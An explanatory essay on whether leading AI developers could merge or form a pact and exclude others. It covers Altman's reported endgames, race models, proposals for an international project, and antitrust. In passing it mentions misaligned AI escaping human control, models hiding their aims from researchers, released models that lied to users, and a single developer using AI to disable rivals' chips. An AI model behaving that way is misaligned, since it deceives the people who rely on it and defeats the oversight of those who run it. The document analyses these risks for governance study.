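# Could a few AI developers merge and shut out the rest of the world?

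## What would it mean for AI developers to merge and shut others out?

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models. Since at least 2008, writers on advanced AI have argued over whether one project could end up in control of the technology, with everyone else locked out. At a staff meeting in October 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described three ways the race towards superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically everything) might end. In two of them, the strongest models come from a single source.

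The account is second-hand. *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, published on 19 October by the American technology news site The Information, relies on two unnamed people who knew what Altman had said, and other outlets have mostly repeated it. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a long Chinese commentary on the report, sensibly cautions that none of this is official OpenAI strategy. Altman was going through proposals that people in the industry had already discussed.

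One option Altman described was an international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would go on competing, but under common safety standards that inspectors could enforce. He called another the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a founder of what is now Google DeepMind, who suggested about ten years ago that countries should share an AI laboratory as they share CERN, the European centre for particle physics. In Altman's version, the main AI companies would merge into one entity, or do their research through it, and the entity would supply new models to cooperating countries. In the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer is first to build AI that can improve itself, grows rich from it, and then "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. Correio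 do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* interprets the phrase figuratively, surely correctly, as cutting rivals off from computing power.

Altman leaned towards the inspectorate, though it is unclear how firmly. Correio do Estado reports that he seemed to support it, while The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he favoured it outright. He rejected the single winner, saying "Obviously I think that one's terrible." According to Infobae, he had made a similar point on a podcast in July, saying it would be terrible for one company, person or model to hold more power than the rest of the world combined, and a disaster in the long run even if it brought some safety at first. He also told his staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for, and that it must not lose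 ground to its competitors in the meantime.

### Forms of combination, forms of exclusion

A merger here means bringing two or more developers under common control. The simplest way is for one company to buy another or for two to agree to become one. In November 2023, just after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Amodei turned down both proposals, as 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) recounts from Reuters' reporting at the time. Companies could also put their research into a joint project, as in the "Demis plan", or a government could order them to consolidate, which would make their consent much less important.

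A pact is looser than a merger, because the developers stay separate and only agree on something, such as how fast to go or what tests a model must pass before release. Altman and two colleagues described both forms in a May 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence. As D'Cruze (2023) summarised it in *ChatGPT maker Sam Altman says superintelligent AI should be regulated*, governments might set up a project, or the leading efforts might agree to limit the growth of AI capability. In September 2026, Ghaffary and Metz reported in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that Altman had raised the possibility of slowing down together with several other laboratories, and had warned that some might not agree. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body, a much milder arrangement. Because each member of a pact keeps its own models, chips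 and staff, a pact is easier to join and to leave than a merger. Here, "combination" means either a merger or a pact.

Shutting others out can also mean several things, and they come apart more than one might expect.

- Exclusion from use means that outsiders cannot run the best models, or get only a weaker version.
- Exclusion from the means to build means that outsiders cannot get the chips, the trained models or the know-how to make their own.
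- Exclusion from income means that the money goes to the combination and its owners, whoever does the using.

A country that joined Altman's "Demis plan" might be in the same position with AI as a country that imports all its oil, which can use as much as it can pay for but owns no wells and gets none of the profit. The entity would supply the country with models, but nothing in the reported version of the plan gives it the ability to build them or a share of the earnings. A country outside the plan might not even get the models.

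AI developers already exclude some customers in mild ways. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone can pay for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, goes only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted and to some of its corporate security customers, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for software developers. Few people would call that shutting out the world. The outcome people hope for or fear is broader and lasts longer, with outsiders unable to buy an equivalent from anyone else or make one themselves.

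### Who would have to combine

A frontier developer is a company or project that trains models at or near the highest capability of its time. In the United States in late 2026, that means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's developer of the Grok models. In China, the candidates are Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu. Europe has Mistral, which is based in Paris. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* says the company is widely seen as the continent's best chance to catch up.

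Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, is a rough guide to how close competing models are. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of its rankings, gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the top overall score, 1527 points, for the last full week of November. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, is 22nd with 1488. Under the standard formula for such ratings, that 39-point gap means voters would prefer the Google model to Kimi K3 about 56 times in 100. For building web pages, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max is three points behind one of OpenAI's newest models, well within the margin of error.

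These rankings come from votes, which measure what people like and only loosely reflect what a model can do. No OpenAI model makes the overall top ten in that table, yet Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, gives the best OpenAI and Anthropic models equal scores. So some companies clearly belong on the list above, while others are borderline. The list still shows how many companies a merger would have to include or stay ahead of. A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would leave out Meta, SpaceXAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer.

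The leading companies also weren't acting as if they were about to merge. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts twelve major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, the six weeks around Altman's meeting, and 44 for the year up to then.

Three technical ideas come up again and again in arguments about whether anyone could pull away from this field.

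**Compute** is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, measured by the calculations they can perform. It is physical, expensive and fairly easy to count, so it is the obvious thing to deny a rival, and the winner in the "Eliezer plan" targets it. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. At the current rate, their yearly revenues are about $81 billion and $70 billion.

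**Open weights** make it harder for developers to shut others out. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. If the developer publishes the file, anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file and customers send requests to its servers, so it can cut them off at any time. Mistral planned an open-weight release for late October. All eight November models in TecAdmin's roundup, including Alibaba's, are closed.

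**Recursive self-improvement** means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which may then speed up further research. Faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. If capability, measured on an imagined single scale, doubles every year, a developer six months ahead of its follower is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Whether AI research can speed up like that is disputed. OpenAI's management takes the possibility seriously enough to work on rules for it. Jagran Josh's *What are Three Paths Outlined by Sam Altman for Safe AI Development?* reproduces a post in which The Information reported on an internal effort, "pacing 2.0", to set limits on systems that can continuously improve themselves.

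### Where the idea comes from

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had a basic version of this argument in 2008, in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single project, perhaps a small one, might build an AI that could rewrite itself. Each improvement would make the AI better at finding the next, so the project could go from unremarkable to far ahead of everyone else before anyone had time to copy it.

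Hanson did not dispute that machines would one day transform the economy, but he denied that it would happen in one place. He imagined a company, UberTool, that claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon overtake the whole economy, and he asked whether an investor should believe it. He compared it to the real team led by Douglas Engelbart, which built the computer mouse and much else in the 1960s with the aim of using better tools to make better tools. Engelbart's ideas changed the world by spreading to other people, and his laboratory did not take over the economy. Hanson expected the same of AI, with many firms each good at some part of the job, buying from one another and copying what works.

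The main question was how much of the improvement stays inside the project that makes it. A small lead can grow if nearly all of it does, but if most of it leaks out or is for sale, the leader's progress helps everyone else advance too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its standard terms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A singleton, a term he had coined some years earlier, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a company, a tyrant, a world government or a machine with no rivals. To work out how a singleton might arise, Bostrom compared the time it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence with the leading project's head start over its nearest rival. If the transition takes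 days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish before the rival starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at about the same time. For anything in between, he thought either outcome was possible.

Joining forces affects both sides of Bostrom's comparison. If the leader combines with its closest rivals, the nearest remaining competitor is further behind, so even a slower passage might be quick enough. Safety can be a motive for this. In its 2018 Charter, as 新智元 recalls, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and instead help, any safety-minded project that came close to general human-level AI first. The idea of melting chips comes from a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky. He argued that whoever first built a sufficiently powerful AI would need to use it to stop others from building one that destroyed the world, and gave "burn all GPUs" as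 an example of the scale of action required. He also wrote that he was not advocating it, which Altman's label for the plan somewhat obscures.

### Five conditions

For a combination of developers to shut out the rest of the world, five things have to be true together.

1. The leading developers combine, by merger or by pact.
2. The combination lasts. No important member defects, that is, leaves or secretly breaks the terms because it expects to do better alone.
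3. Outsiders cannot catch up in time. The capability lag, meaning the time a follower needs to reach a level the leaders have already reached, is longer than the combination needs to secure its position.
4. The combination can withhold access and gains, and the people who run it choose to.
5. No government stops it or takes it over.

None of these conditions is absurd. Suppose each has a 60% chance of being met, and that they are independent. Then the chance of all five is 0.6^5, or about 8%. For the whole outcome to have an even chance, each condition would need a probability of about 87%. Stories about the future usually sound more probable than this because each step seems reasonable on its own and people don't multiply the probabilities together.

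But multiplying the probabilities can also mislead. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with even odds at each. Trump won, and Yudkowsky later named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has got through three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the fourth are probably better than even. The correct method is to estimate each condition's probability assuming the earlier ones have already come true.

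Among AI developers, a large lead is the factor most likely to make all the conditions hold at once. If the leading group is years ahead, outsiders cannot catch up soon. Customers have no good substitute, so the group can credibly threaten to withhold access. A member thinking of leaving has fewer good alternatives. Governments may also come to depend on the companies they would have to confront.

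A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the leading developers get very far ahead of everyone else. With such a lead, each condition has a 90% chance of holding, and without it, 50%. Averaged over the two cases, each condition still has a 60% chance. Yet the chance that all five hold is now about 17%, twice the earlier figure, and about six-sevenths of that comes from the case with the large lead. Anyone deciding how worried or hopeful to be therefore has good reason to study closely whether such a lead is possible at all.

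Some of these conditions make others less likely, though. A developer that is far ahead has little reason to share its position, and if it shuts out the world by itself, as in the "Eliezer plan", it needs only the last three conditions (about 22%, at 60% each and again assuming independence). Adding members to a merger leaves fewer rivals outside but more people inside who might defect. A government that orders a merger can hold it together by force of law, but then the government decides who gets the models. A lead big enough to frighten competitors would also frighten ministers, who might act before it grew.

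## Would a merger of the leading developers make AI safer?

A developer that thinks AI could escape human control has a reason to merge unrelated to profit. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes time, and a developer that takes that time may see a rival release first and win the customers, staff and investment. All the developers might prefer to be careful but still rush because they expect to lose otherwise. If they merge, they no longer need to beat each other to a release. According to Infobae, the "Demis plan", one of Altman's three endgames, aims to remove this incentive to rush.

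Pooling compute could also lengthen the lead over whoever stays outside. Suppose three developers with equal amounts of compute merge while the largest training runs are quadrupling in size every year. Tripling the compute for one run would put the merged developer about nine and a half months ahead of where each would have been alone. It could spend some of those months on testing, or pause to work out why a model was behaving strangely, and still come first. But the gain comes only once, and only if the merged developer stops using its chips for three separate products.

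A merger could also make model weights harder to steal. Three developers have three networks to protect and three workforces that a spy might join, and a thief needs to succeed only once. A merged developer could put all its security staff in one place.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument about competition into a small mathematical game in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

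A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, ability matters much more than skipping precautions, so a team gains little by skipping them.

If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, they are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε, but only if that team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that value is above 1.

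A team with more rivals has less reason to be careful. It is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, but it gains as much as before from being a little more careless.

In the model, when teams know their own capability but not their rivals', strong teams are careful while weak ones take risks. When all teams know each other's capability, the leader only has to consider the second-placed team. It sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, the degree of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Between bitter enemies, e is 1, so the safety level equals the lead. A larger lead therefore lets the leader be more cautious, which is the basic argument for pooling compute.

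The table applies their formulas to a race with µ = 2 and e = 1, and gives the chance of disaster.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

If three of the five teams merge, three teams remain, and the risk falls in every column. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging groups to merge. But they also found that extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

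In the table, the risk is higher when teams know more. This counts against a pact, because developers that agree to pace themselves together will probably have to show each other their progress. But a pact might also make them less hostile, which greatly reduces the risk in this model. Halving e among the five teams, without any merger, cuts the risk from 60% to 20% if they know nobody's capability, and from 67% to about 45% in the other two cases. In each case, this lowers the risk more than merging three of the five teams does.

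The percentages mean little in themselves because they depend on the values of µ and e. A more serious limitation is that any team in the model can be perfectly safe if it goes slowly enough, so a team without rivals would choose s = 1 and run no risk. Real developers don't know how to take every precaution, and a lone developer could still be careless because its managers were overconfident or its government wanted results by a certain date. However, the model also gives a merged team no extra capability, so it understates how much a merger might increase the leader's lead.

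### Proposals for joining forces

OpenAI wanted to avoid a rushed race in the last stages before artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it promised in its 2018 Charter to help a rival that was ahead. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise covered only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

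OpenAI would have to judge whether the rival shared its values, whether it was careful enough and how close it was, just when OpenAI had the most to lose by saying yes. The promise also would not clearly apply if the two were level, which is when the race would be tightest.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published five new principles in April and left out the promise. The nearest equivalent is his expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve a serious safety problem before going further. Collaborating temporarily is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop competing. OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including the promise, in June 2026, so the company had apparently stopped repeating the promise without withdrawing it.

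In the same post, Altman prefers power spread among people to power held by a handful of companies. He wants wide access for users, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he does not propose a range of competing providers. A single merged developer could provide wide access if it sold to everyone.

*Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a post on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes his early wish to gather the best AI developers into one team, which people sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 ended that hope and angered him. The Indian news site The Wire, reviewing the same book, counts his later idea, a CERN for AI, among the failed experiments in governing the technology. CERN is an imperfect model because it has no commercial rivals and publishes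 its results, and a project meant to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands could hardly publish its own.

By April 2026, Hassabis was describing DeepMind as only one actor, alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories, according to Fortune (2026). He still wanted international coordination but thought it would be very hard. In July he called for an American watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reports that he compared the watchdog's eventual international role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. When Altman attached Hassabis's name to the merger plan in October, Hassabis was campaigning for something much closer to the inspectorate.

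The philosopher William MacAskill describes a joint project in far more detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. He wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time, so that it can slow down if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence.

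The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

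The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release model weights or what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. Half the data centres would be in the United States, so a future president might be tempted to seize them. In response, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. If it proves technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

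The treaty would exclude countries that kept training frontier models outside the project from AI-related trade with the members. The plan would also bring AGI forward, which MacAskill would gladly accept in exchange for the ability to stop and start development. But he is only tentatively in favour, because he worries that the project would be more bureaucratic than well-regulated private companies, make worse decisions and concentrate power more.

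### One Western project or several?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined those worries in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They asked what would happen if the West, by which they mostly mean the United States, merged its AI projects or shut down all but the leading one. Either step would need a lot of government involvement.

They expected a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and a government can regulate several companies without merging them. Competition also gives developers some reasons to be careful. They may look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and build models that customers can trust.

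The point about customers now looks weaker. In a later exchange under Davidson and Hadshar's post, a critic noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the critic, had switched to them because the models were more capable. The person who replied accepted this but doubted that a government-led project would do much better by default.

Competition with China makes it harder to judge whether a merger would make AI safer. Pooling American compute should lengthen the American lead, and a longer lead would make it easier for the United States to slow down. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, and the American lead might not grow at all. China might also try to hold the Americans back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And even with a long lead,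 politicians who had promoted the merger as the way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race between the two countries.

One commenter objected that a government might merge the developers to make AI safe, which should alarm China less. The reply was that a merger to beat China seemed much more likely. That is probably right about governments. But developers could also arrange a merger themselves and give safety as the reason, though Beijing might not believe them.

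Davidson and Hadshar also thought a single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Some readers considered that an advantage, because slower progress would give safety researchers more time. They disagreed about whether history shows that centralizing research slows it down. Nuclear fusion had many competing projects in the 1960s, until most of the funding went to tokamaks, which are doughnut-shaped reactors, and progress became very slow. Some blamed the concentration of funding, while others thought fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics. The Manhattan Project was centralized and fast, but it is weak evidence about merging rivals because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it.

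Whoever is right about fusion, a merger can't easily deliver both of the benefits people claim for it. Slowing down would give safety researchers more time but let outsiders get closer, while speeding up would extend the merged developer's lead but bring dangerous AI sooner. The developer could rush ahead and then stop, as MacAskill intends, but this works only if it does stop. A single project could pause more easily, as several commenters pointed out, because fewer people would have to agree. If researchers saw a model hiding its aims from them, they could halt the work and investigate.

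A commenter who favoured a single project used made-up numbers to argue that it would lower the risk of theft. If a thief had a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one central project, and an independent 50% chance at each of three companies, the chance of at least one theft from the three would be about 88%. Even if splitting the effort cut the thief's chance at each company to 33%, the combined chance would still be about 70%. Companies also vary in how much they care about security, and the thief needs only one that cares too little.

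But a thief might try harder to steal from a merged project. Davidson and Hadshar expected a single national project to attract more serious attacks, and earlier ones, before its defences were ready. A very large project might also be harder to protect, for example if it had 1,000 staff where three companies had 300 between them. If the government can provide good security to several companies, or require it of them, they don't need to merge to get it. One reply in the comments estimated that the government could protect between two and five companies to a high standard. Overall, Davidson and Hadshar thought a merger was more likely to keep the weights from minor thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more motive after a merger.

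Concentration of power influenced their conclusion most, though it did not fully settle the question. A single project would have no Western competitor pushing it to sell better models to more people for less money, so the rest of the world would probably get less access to advanced AI. It would also work more closely with the government, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Rules could reduce some of these risks, for example by letting many companies sell services built on the project's models and barring the project itself from political lobbying. But the project or the government could abandon those rules later, whereas a company with competitors has to keep customers happy to survive.

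They think the effect of a merger is very unclear, but their best guess is that it would be bad on balance. That judgment depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% should accept much more concentration of power for the same proportional cut in that risk. In reply to a similar objection, they said that even if the risk is high, a merger might not help, because a fiercer race with China could increase the risk. They also think that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

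A commenter argued that merging would make AI safer even if nobody were racing. The commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and unsafe systems, with each extra project adding another draw. If each project has a 5% chance of producing an uncontrollable system, six projects have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. The commenter also thought that destroying is easier than defending, so safe systems would not make up for an unsafe one.

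Davidson replied that a single responsible developer might make the others safer, either by finding a reliable way to control AI and sharing it, or by producing such clear evidence of danger that the others changed course. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the control problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. But he expected this to hold only for some years, because once AI can design weapons that threaten the whole world, one irresponsible developer could be enough to cause a disaster.

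Both treat the projects as more independent than they are. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so if a safety method fails for one, it may well fail for all. In that case, extra projects add less danger than the urn suggests and less protection than Davidson hoped. A later message in the exchange includes a guess that two projects would be better than either one or six.

### Who would catch the mistakes?

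In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He rejects the conclusion that a few organisations should therefore control it. "Safety is error correction," he writes. Medicine and aviation became safer because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes in the open.

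Konwinski gives a recent example. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could silently make its product's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Researchers protested, and the company reversed it. Konwinski was bothered most by Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make the decision.

Konwinski criticises a handful of closed companies, but his argument is stronger against a single merged company. A flaw in its training methods would affect every leading model at once. Nobody outside would have comparable models or know-how, and customers who disliked what they found would have no better alternative. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post feared a misaligned AI with no equals much more than one that coexisted with powerful AIs on humanity's side.

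The best reply is that the independent critics needed to catch errors don't have to be competitors. Air accident investigators, for example, don't build aircraft. A merged developer could let in outside testers, or answer to several governments that distrust one another, as in MacAskill's plan. Another suggestion from the comments was to have one organisation do only the basic training and the testing for catastrophic risks, while more than five companies adapt and sell the models. Those companies would use the models every day and have good reason to complain about faults. Konwinski's own remedy, a publicly minded research commons with enough compute to work on frontier AI, could also supply critics, though he admits it would not match the largest developers' budgets.

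Another weakness of his comparison with aviation is that engineers learned much of what they know about air safety from crashes. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance to try again, limiting the number of attempts matters more than learning quickly from each one.

But outside critics can look for faults only as long as the merged developer, or the government behind it, gives them access. A competitor has its own models and researchers, and it looks for faults because it can profit from finding them. Davidson and Hadshar had not seen a plan that explained what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

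## How far have AI developers already combined, and does competition law stand in the way?

By December 2026 no two frontier developers had merged. The closest any came may have been in November 2023, when OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger and Dario Amodei declined. The board was in crisis and lost most of its members when Sam Altman returned a few days later, so its approach is weak evidence that the two companies would ever choose to combine.

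Several AI companies have been sold, but each deal joined companies that mostly do different work. In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI (now SpaceXAI) in a share exchange that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Elon Musk already controlled both. The deal gave xAI a richer parent, and Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* still lists it among the leading developers. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers share open-weight models. An owner could use deals like these to favour its own products, but they don't reduce the number of companies training frontier models.

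### Stakes, contracts and hired teams

Ties short of a merger are much more extensive. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026). Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic, although Google trains competing models. These investors also sell computing power to the developers, so some of the money they invest returns to them as revenue. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amazon's holding in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, recorded about $28.7 billion of similar paper gains.

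Anthropic rents computing power from its rivals' owners. Its filing for a stock market listing disclosed about $657 billion in infrastructure deals with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*

Sharma's view that such holdings create only the appearance of competition seems too strong. If a company owns 15% of a rival and wins business from it that was worth $100 in profit, it loses $15 through its shares and keeps $85, so it still has plenty of reason to compete. The price cuts of 2026, which Persuasion reports reached 75% at some developers, also look like real competition. The supply contracts are a better reason for concern. As Vaithyanathan points out, a company that sells computing power to a developer can learn about the developer's plans and usage through billing and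 board access, and developers that build on one supplier's systems from the start find it hard to leave.

Large companies have also absorbed smaller developers by hiring their staff. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to Windsurf, a startup that made AI coding tools, for a licence to its technology. Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers went to work at Google DeepMind. Google bought no shares, and Windsurf could license the same technology to others. National Law Review's *How AI talent deals are testing Clayton Act Section 7* describes similar arrangements between Microsoft and Inflection, Google and Character.AI, and Amazon and Adept. In each case the startup remained a separate company but lost many of its most valuable staff.

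The leading companies have stayed separate, but these deals have probably removed some others that might have reached the frontier. Inflection, for example, was training its own large models when Microsoft hired its leaders.

### Why merger law missed most of these deals

Vaithyanathan counts eight deals that competition authorities in Britain, Germany, Brazil and the European Union have examined since late 2023. The authorities decided that nearly all the deals fell outside merger law. The table shows how they treated five of the best-known ones.

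| Deal | What tied the companies together | How authorities treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Investment, computing contracts, rights to OpenAI's technology | Britain and Germany: outside merger law |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Investment and a cloud partnership | Britain: outside merger law |
| Microsoft and Mistral | Small investment and a distribution partnership | Britain and Brazil: outside merger law |
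| Google and Character.AI | Hired staff and a technology licence | Brazil: outside merger law |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Hired staff and a technology licence | Britain: cleared on the merits. Brazil: ordered a merger review. EU: closed its procedure |

Competition authorities can usually review a deal only if one company has gained control of another, however much influence the investor has. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy through its funding, its informal access to OpenAI's management and its role as a supplier of computing power, but concluded that Microsoft could not determine what OpenAI did. OpenAI had found other investors and a bank credit line, and Microsoft had given up being its only supplier of computing power in return for a right to match other suppliers' offers.

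In October 2025 Microsoft also gave up that right, in the restructuring that set its stake at about 27%. Vaithyanathan stresses that OpenAI still depended on Microsoft in other ways. But the two companies were moving away from common control, and Microsoft had lost its best way to stop OpenAI from taking its business to other suppliers.

Brazil came closest to looking past the form of a deal when it used a discretionary power to review Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection, reasoning that the arrangement was economically similar to an ordinary purchase. American officials have also become more suspicious of hiring deals. David Wong argues in a *Yale Law Journal* comment, summarised by National Law Review, that a skilled team can count as an asset, and American merger law covers purchases of assets. No court has yet settled the point, but if courts agreed, a company could no longer avoid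 review just by hiring a startup's team instead of buying the startup.

### Would rising costs or a crash push rivals together?

Around 2024, a post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, predicted that costs would force developers to combine. About a dozen major companies were then competing. The post argued that success depended almost entirely on compute and that competitors could copy any of OpenAI's methods within six to twelve months, so small developers would have to join bigger ones. It suggested that within two years there might be only two or three major players, perhaps xAI with Meta, Anthropic with Google, and OpenAI with Microsoft and Apple. A few years later there might be just one in the United States and one in China.

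One reply agreed that costs would rise enormously but doubted that mergers would follow. A single training system might cost between $200 billion and $1 trillion by 2027–2029. A developer would already need to be so successful to raise $200 billion for one that investors might consider paying $1 trillion. A developer that successful could raise the money without a partner, and a less successful one would stop expanding, so it wouldn't need a partner either. Another reply noted that training a model of a given quality gets cheaper over time, so a company that falls slightly behind can spend much less and remain competitive.

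So far the sceptics have been closer to the truth. xAI joined SpaceX instead of Meta, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of compute without merging. But both are paying for it with money from investors and lenders, who expect profits and could stop providing it.

Persuasion reports that AI companies took on $570 billion of new debt in 2026, and that developers have been selling access to their models below cost. Selling below cost is a bet on outlasting competitors and raising prices later. A company that loses the bet may have few options. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic cannot cancel $498 billion of its $657 billion in infrastructure deals, even if it never uses the capacity. If revenue fell well short of expectations, Anthropic would still owe that money, and selling itself to a richer company might be the only alternative to bankruptcy.

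Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the American communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. He compares this danger to the railway busts of the nineteenth century. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate that American spending on data centres will average 3.63% of national income a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24% for railways from 1870 to 1890. The railway boom brought financial panics in 1873, 1893 and 1896, and the same era produced the trusts, alliances of businesses that could charge monopoly prices.

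A crash is the most plausible route to a merger of frontier developers, because they would not need to trust each other or agree about safety. The likely buyers would be companies with other sources of income, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which already own parts of the developers and know their finances. But Google's parent was spending more cash than it took in during 2026, according to Common Dreams, so the buyers might also be short of money. A crash could also help outsiders catch up, because bankrupt companies would have to sell their chips and data centres cheaply, and the survivors might train smaller models until investors regained confidence.

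### The 2026 pact

AI developers have moved closer to a pact than to a merger. In July 2026 the leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Hassabis published his proposal for an American standards body the same month.

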